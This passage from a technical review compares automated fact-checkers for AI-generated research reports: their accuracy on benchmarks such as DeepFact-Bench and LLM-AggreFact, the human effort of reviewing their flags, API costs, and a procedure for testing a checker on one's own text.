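In a follow-up test on 714 new Wikipedia claims, the tool agent scored 54.2% and the single search scored 55.7%. The 95% interval for the difference (agent minus single search) was −5.2 to +2.1 points, so a large benefit on such claims is unlikely. On AVeriTeC, the agent led by six points, with an interval of −3 to +15, but there was no follow-up test. More searching could still be worthwhile for real-world claims like those in AVeriTeC.

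Other evidence suggests that extra searches are often wasted. Xie and colleagues found that models often repeat nearly the same query. Stopping FIRE after two similar queries or results in a row cut its search costs from $0.44 to $0.29, with little change in accuracy. They also traced 44 of FIRE's 135 errors to problems with the test claims or their labels, and 26 to faulty or overly strict reasoning, none of which more searching would fix.

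Search matters more in some other tasks. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) studies questions that take many searches to answer. For five of the six agents tested, most errors occurred when the agent had not found the key evidence. Supplying the evidence raised accuracy from 59.5% to 87.5%, but a different model, GPT-4o, then answered the questions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to search. The paper attributes the missed evidence to poor queries rather than a poor search engine, which suggests that agents need to write better queries and may not need to search more.

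#### Political claims and FEVER

In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a language model could send any number of queries to a second model, which searched the web and summarised the results. On political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, search raised the macro-F1 of a GPT-4 model from 58.9% to 71.7%. On FEVER 2.0 it made almost no difference (84.7% without search and 84.6% with it).

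Tian and colleagues suggest that the FEVER claims are simpler and that the models had probably already seen the relevant Wikipedia pages in training. Political claims more often depend on recent news.

PolitiFact had also supplied the correct labels, and it was the source the system used most, so in some cases the search may have found the published answer. When PolitiFact was blocked, a version of the system with a different search tool scored 66.9% instead of 70.3%, still better than without search. The models are old, and the margins of error are wide.

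Tian and colleagues compared search with no search, while Pavlíček and colleagues compared several searches with one, so their results don't contradict each other. The first search may provide most of the benefit. Pavlíček and colleagues cite work on question answering by McCleary and Ghawaly, who found that accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off.

#### What the experiment leaves open

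The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a wrong verdict calls for more searching, but much weaker evidence against deep-research checkers in general. It used one small model, and a stronger one might write better queries and use the results better. Most of the claims were short, while sentences in research reports often combine several findings. The researchers also developed the system using all 293 claims, which could have affected the comparisons in ways they didn't measure.

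Pavlíček and colleagues mainly varied the number and choice of search queries, and the judge always read a few short passages. Their experiment therefore didn't test the effect of questioning each document closely, which may be where DeepFact-Eval's advantage comes from.

### Judging when the documents are supplied

Judges make many mistakes even when they don't have to search for evidence. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), supplies the documents, so a judge only has to decide whether they support the claim. The benchmark now combines 11 datasets, labelled by expert annotators according to its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. A system's score is its average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, so guessing would score about 50%.

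The best systems score about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their own system scored 79.51% on 29,320 claims, compared with 79.45% for the best rival on the leaderboard in November 2026. They sell the system, but its lead is far too small to matter (the 95% interval for its score is 78.47% to 80.53%). The system asks two models, and usually a third, questions about each claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson switched off its web search for the test.

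Scores are much lower on ExpertQA, the set of answers to experts' questions. GauntletScore gets 59.98% there, and the six leading rivals get 59.0% to 60.6%. GauntletScore accepted 60.5% of the supported claims and rejected 59.5% of the unsupported ones, so it wasn't much better than guessing, and it wasn't especially strict or lenient.

Poor labels explain some of this. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. Of the 100 they took from ExpertQA, 14 were ambiguous. The number labelled supported rose from 50 to 57 after the corrections, so at least seven others had been mislabelled, making at least 21 problem cases in 100 (calculated from the published counts).

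After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. This increase probably overstates the effect of bad labels, because people reviewed only the examples where at least one model had disagreed with the label.

The judges still make mistakes on LLM-AggreFact, even though most of its claims need only a single passage. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a very small judge, with 1 billion parameters, and sorted its errors. Its most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document (5.3% of all examples), followed by failing to combine information from several sentences (4.6%). On the scientific claims in SciFact, it was more often too strict, and 41.4% of its errors there came from rejecting claims because the document didn't explicitly state every part.

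Longer documents also seem harder to judge. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those with 800 or more, though the mix of datasets also changes with length. A checker that opens whole documents avoids the gaps in snippets, but it may make the judge's task harder.

Hobbs and Hinson also traced each verdict to the stage that decided it. Their first two models both confidently accepted 5,911 claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. But these were only 20% of the claims, and the system needed its third model for nearly all the rest.

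## Choosing a checker: errors, review work and cost

The table shows how three checkers would handle a report with 200 claims, each a full sentence, of which 20 are unsupported, if they made mistakes at the rates calculated earlier from DeepFact-Bench. The last three rows assume 100 unsupported claims instead. "Errors" are all unsupported claims in the report, including those that are only unproven, and a checker "flags" a claim when it labels it unsupported.

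| Checker | Errors in the report | Supported claims flagged | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 20 | 107 | 16 | 4 | 13% |
| GPT-Researcher | 20 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 69% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 20 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 42% |
| SAFE | 100 | 59 | 80 | 20 | 57% |
| GPT-Researcher | 100 | 1 | 22 | 78 | 95% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 100 | 12 | 77 | 23 | 87% |

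SAFE catches the most errors, but with 20 errors in the report, its flags are almost useless. A claim it flags has a 13% chance of being an error, compared with 10% for a claim picked at random. GPT-Researcher's few flags are worth reading, but 8% of the claims it accepts are still errors, which is hardly better than not checking.

When half the claims are errors, most flags from any of the three checkers are correct, and missed errors become the bigger concern. Even DeepFact-Eval would miss 23 errors.

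### The work of reviewing flags

A person has to review each claim that a checker flags. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit effort" as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. It argues that automating a report is only worthwhile if verifying the report takes far less effort than producing it. The paper doesn't measure audit effort, but suggests estimating it from the number of sources and reasoning steps behind a claim. That seems crude, since one long technical paper can take longer to check than five short web pages.

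Figures from Huang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost of reviewing a flag. Building their benchmark of 944 claims took over 400 hours, and on the test set the first, unaided labelling used 65.5% of the experts' time. If the same share applied to all the claims, unaided labelling took about 17 minutes per claim. In the first audit, where the experts had a checker's written rationale, each claim took a little over half as long, and in later audits about 30% as long. These per-claim times are calculated from the published totals. Some of the saving must come from the experts already knowing the claims, so 10 minutes per flag seems a reasonable guess for a new reviewer. At the experts' pay of roughly $30 an hour, each flag would cost about $5 to review.

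At 10 minutes per flag, reviewing the flags on the report with 20 errors would take about 20 hours for SAFE, six for DeepFact-Eval and one for GPT-Researcher. SAFE's flags may take longer, because many of them probably mean only that the search found nothing, so the reviewer would have to start looking for evidence from scratch.

### What the checks cost

Huang and colleagues estimated the cost per claim from OpenAI's December 2025 prices for GPT-4.1. The last two columns apply their results to the example report.

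| Checker | Price per claim | Accuracy on DeepFact-Bench | Price for 200 claims | Errors missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | $1.16 | 83.4% | $232 | 5 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | $0.30 | 77.9% | $60 | 8 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | $0.21 | 76.3% | $42 | 9 |
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | 69.1% | $36 | 16 |
| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | $0.28 | 68.3% | $56 | 16 |

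They give no prices for the snippet-based checkers and call their cost negligible. Xie and colleagues paid about 0.6 cents per atomic claim to run SAFE with a cheap model, and GPT-4.1 would cost more.

The grouped versions save money by checking related claims together, with shared context and evidence. EAVer, from Zheng and colleagues, shares searches in a similar way. A cost of about $1.08 per group plus $0.09 per claim fits the prices fairly well, so most of the saving comes from the first few claims in a group. Going from five to ten claims per group saves only another 9 cents per claim.

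Checking claims in groups of five lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, and checking them in groups of ten lowers it by 7.1. In the example, checking claims one at a time costs $172 more than checking them in fives and catches three more errors, or about $57 per extra error. If the report had 100 errors, checking one at a time would catch 15 more, at about $11 each.

Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget raised its cost by more than half without improving its accuracy, probably because more searching doesn't make a lenient judge stricter. DeepFact-Eval in groups of ten would cost slightly less than GPT-Researcher with the larger budget and would catch 11 of the 20 errors instead of four.

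#### Prices with current models

The table below shows what the same checks would cost with three GPT-6 models at OpenAI's current prices. It assumes each check uses as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as it did with GPT-4.1.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | DeepFact-Eval, 200 claims | In groups of five | GPT-Researcher, 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
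| GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | $232 | $60 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1,220 | $312 | $195 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $244 | $62 | $39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $12 | $3 | $2 |

The Luna cost figure for DeepFact-Eval is probably too low. It assumes that a second model, five times cheaper than the main one, writes the document summaries, as GPT-4.1 mini did, but Luna might have to write them itself.

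OpenAI also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and bills the text they return as input tokens. DeepFact-Eval can make ten searches per claim, so the 200 claims could need 2,000 searches and $20 in search fees, which is more than the cost of using Luna as the model.

Without DeepFact-Bench scores for these models, we can't tell whether Luna is good enough. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy fell to 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, and that loss was bigger than the one caused by grouping claims. Anyone on a small budget would probably benefit from comparing a cheap model that checks claims one at a time with a better model that checks them in groups.

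### Which checker for which job

The right choice depends on how much harm a missed error does. If *L* is the cost of one missed error in dollars, then

total cost = price of the check + $5 × flags + *L* × missed errors.

For the report with 20 errors, at the December 2025 prices:

- If *L* is below about $15, no check is worth its cost.
- Between about $20 and $60, the grouped versions of DeepFact-Eval are cheapest overall.
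- Above about $60, it pays to check claims one at a time.
- Above about $300, SAFE comes out ahead, because it misses slightly fewer errors. I wouldn't put weight on this last threshold: it rests on a difference of eight claims in the benchmark.

GPT-Researcher is cheapest only when a missed error costs between $15 and $20. If the report contains 100 errors, checking claims one at a time is already cheaper than checking them in groups of five once a missed error costs about $17. All these thresholds assume that the reviewer judges every flag correctly, which is optimistic because the benchmark's experts were often wrong when they worked alone.

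The grouped versions seem good enough for screening, where the aim is to find reports that need a closer look. Checking claims in groups of ten, DeepFact-Eval would flag about 31 claims in the report with 20 errors and 68 in the one with 100. SAFE would flag 123 and 139, so its counts barely distinguish the two reports.

Before publication, a missed error is usually worse than a few minutes of review. Zheng and colleagues agree, and prefer the model with the lower false support rate when two have similar macro-F1. That favours running DeepFact-Eval on one claim at a time and reviewing every claim it flags. About five errors would still get through, so a person should also check the most important claims it accepted.

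Scoring a language model is different because only the total matters. If *p* is the share of claims that are really supported, *r* is the checker's recall and *f* is its false support rate, the share it accepts is

*a* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the report with 20 errors, 90% of claims are supported, but SAFE would accept 38% of all claims, GPT-Researcher 97% and DeepFact-Eval 82%. The formula corrects each figure to 90% if *r* and *f* are right for the text being checked.

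The formula works badly when *r* and *f* are close together. With DeepFact-Eval, the share accepted is 26 points higher for the report with 20 errors than for the one with 100, but with SAFE or GPT-Researcher it is only 8 points higher. Chance variation could easily hide a real difference between two models when the gap is that small.

### Using a cheap checker first

A two-stage check accepts the claims SAFE confirms and sends the rest to DeepFact-Eval. In the report with 20 errors, SAFE confirms 77 of the 200 claims, including four of the errors. Checking the other 123 with DeepFact-Eval costs $143, compared with $232 for all 200 (ignoring SAFE's own cost).

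If the two checkers err independently, DeepFact-Eval misses 23% of the 16 errors that reach it, or about four. The combination misses about eight errors in total, compared with five if DeepFact-Eval checks everything. It also leaves less to review, because it flags 13 supported claims instead of 21.

The two checkers' errors may well be correlated. In the benchmark, both used GPT-4.1 and searched Google, so the same misleading page could lead both to a wrong verdict. Claims about obscure papers are probably hard for both as well.

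These numbers would change if the two checkers made the same mistakes. An error is missed if either checker accepts it, so the number missed could fall from eight to five if both tend to accept the same errors, or rise to nine if they never do. Shared mistakes would also mean more review work. If DeepFact-Eval's wrong flags fall mostly on claims that SAFE also flagged, up to 21 supported claims would still need review.

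Checking all 200 claims in groups of five looks like a better option, because it also misses about eight errors but costs $60 instead of $143. Although it flags eight more supported claims, reviewing those costs only about $40. The two-stage check gets worse as errors become more common. With 100 errors, it would miss about 38, compared with 23 for DeepFact-Eval alone, and save only $71.

### Claims without a citation

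Reports rarely repeat a citation in every sentence that relies on it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports, sort claims into six types:

- A: the sentence has its own citation.
- B: the supporting citation is elsewhere in the same paragraph or section.
- C: the supporting citation is in an earlier paragraph or section.
- D: the sentence only restates or introduces other parts of the report.
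- E: the claim needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge.
- F: the claim needs evidence, but the report gives no source.

The program checks types A to C against the cited pages. For types B and C, a language model finds the earlier sentences the claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations. In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence attributes the gain to layering different materials, and the program checks that explanation against the same source. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane has no source to inherit, so it is type F.

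In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 37.5% of the claims of types A to C had no citation of their own. They estimate that tracing citations raises the share the program can check from 62.5% to about 91%. The 91% figure is probably too high, because it seems to rely on tests with claims that the program had already sorted into the right type, and its sorting was mediocre (an F1 of 68% across the six types).

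Han and colleagues' method found 74% of the right citations. A simpler method, which collects every citation within a fixed distance of the claim, found 93% at its widest setting but also collected more irrelevant ones. An irrelevant page mostly adds reading, while a missing one can make a good claim look unsupported, so the simpler method may be the better choice when the extra reading is manageable.

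The program costs only $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about 19 cents for the example report, because the pages to read are already known. When claims that cite the same page were checked in groups of 20, F1 rose from 87% to 92%. Giving the judge only the most relevant passages cut the cost further, but F1 fell back to 87%. Grouping may have worked better here than it did for DeepFact-Eval because claims that cite the same page need the same evidence.

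The F1 scores are a weak measure of how well the system catches errors, though, because the test had 82 supported claims and only five unsupported ones. A checker that accepted every claim would score 97% (a calculation not in the paper). On a second test that included deliberately altered claims, the final version was right 88.5% of the time.

A cheap citation check can't catch a false claim copied accurately from a bad source. It makes sense to run one on claims of types A to C, then send the failures, the type F claims and the most important remaining claims to a deep-research checker. Type E claims also deserve a quick look, because a false statement can be mistaken for common knowledge.

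### "Not found" and "false"

Grouping contradicted claims with claims that lack evidence is fine for comparing checkers, but a person correcting a report needs to know which kind each claim is. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while one without evidence may only need a better source or more cautious wording.

Han and colleagues' program has separate verdicts for a page that contradicts the claim, a page that doesn't contain enough information, and a page that it couldn't open, for example because of a paywall. Failing to open a page is no evidence for or against the claim, but their factuality score is the share of all type A to C claims that are supported, so a report loses points for citing a paywalled journal.

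Reviewers should treat a "contradicted" verdict as a reason to check a claim first, not as proof that it is false. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* sometimes answered "Wrong" when it had only failed to confirm the claim. Han and colleagues' annotators had no separate label for contradiction, so nobody has measured how accurate their program's "contradicted" verdicts are.

### Whole sentences or atomic claims

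Checking atomic claims shows an editor which part of a sentence to fix. It is also a fairer way to score models that write sentences of different lengths, since a long sentence has more chances to fail.

Checking each fact in a sentence separately costs more, however. If the 200 sentences contain three facts each, DeepFact-Eval would need 600 checks, or $696. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. For a report nearing publication, it is probably better to judge whole sentences and have the checker name the part that failed. Another option is to check the facts from one sentence as a group. If a group costs about $1.08 plus $0.09 per claim, as estimated above, three facts would cost about $1.35, slightly more than the $1.16 for checking the whole sentence once. There are no published results for this kind of grouping.

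### Which claims to check first

Huang and colleagues chose claims for their experts by importance and risk. They rated importance from 5 to 1 and gave each level a share of the sample. The last column applies their example shares to a budget of 40 claims.

| Importance | Meaning | Share | Claims out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The main conclusion fails without it | 40% | 16 |
| 4 | Key evidence for a level 5 claim | 35% | 14 |
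| 3 | Useful background or secondary evidence | 20% | 8 |
| 2 | Minor detail | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | Irrelevant or redundant | 0% | 0 |

If a level has too few claims to fill its places, the unused places go to the other levels. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker has flagged get a higher weight. Suppose 5 of a level's 20 claims are flagged, and a flagged claim has three times the weight of an unflagged one (an invented figure). The first claim drawn then has a 50% chance (15/30) of being flagged, compared with 25% if all claims had equal weight.

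This helps only if the flags are informative. SAFE's flags would add little in the report with 20 errors, while GPT-Researcher's six would be a good place to start.

Sampling this way finds errors efficiently, but the sample's error rate will be higher than the whole report's. Anyone who also wants to estimate the report's error rate should draw a separate random sample, or give each claim less weight the more likely it was to be picked.

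### Testing a checker on one's own text

The error rates behind all these figures come from 15 reports in five fields, so it is worth measuring them again before relying on a checker.

1. Draw about 100 claims at random from typical reports, and label them with evidence before looking at the checker's verdicts. This gives a rough base rate.
2. Add known-answer claims. For supported ones, Huang and colleagues used narrow claims with a citation and confirmed that the source backed them. For unsupported ones, they altered real sentences to imitate mistakes in collecting evidence (crediting the wrong paper), analysing it (changing a number) or generalising from it (dropping a condition).
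3. Aim for at least 50 unsupported claims in total. A false support rate of 23% measured on 50 claims has a margin of error of about 12 points, and on ten claims about 26.
4. Put the altered sentences into the copy of the report that the checker reads, so that it can't spot them by comparing them with the originals.
5. Run the checker, then review every disagreement with the labels and a random sample of the agreements.
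6. Calculate recall and the false support rate, keeping natural and planted errors apart. Time how long it takes to review ten or twenty flags.
7. Put these numbers and current prices into the total-cost formula, and repeat the test after any change of model or search tool.
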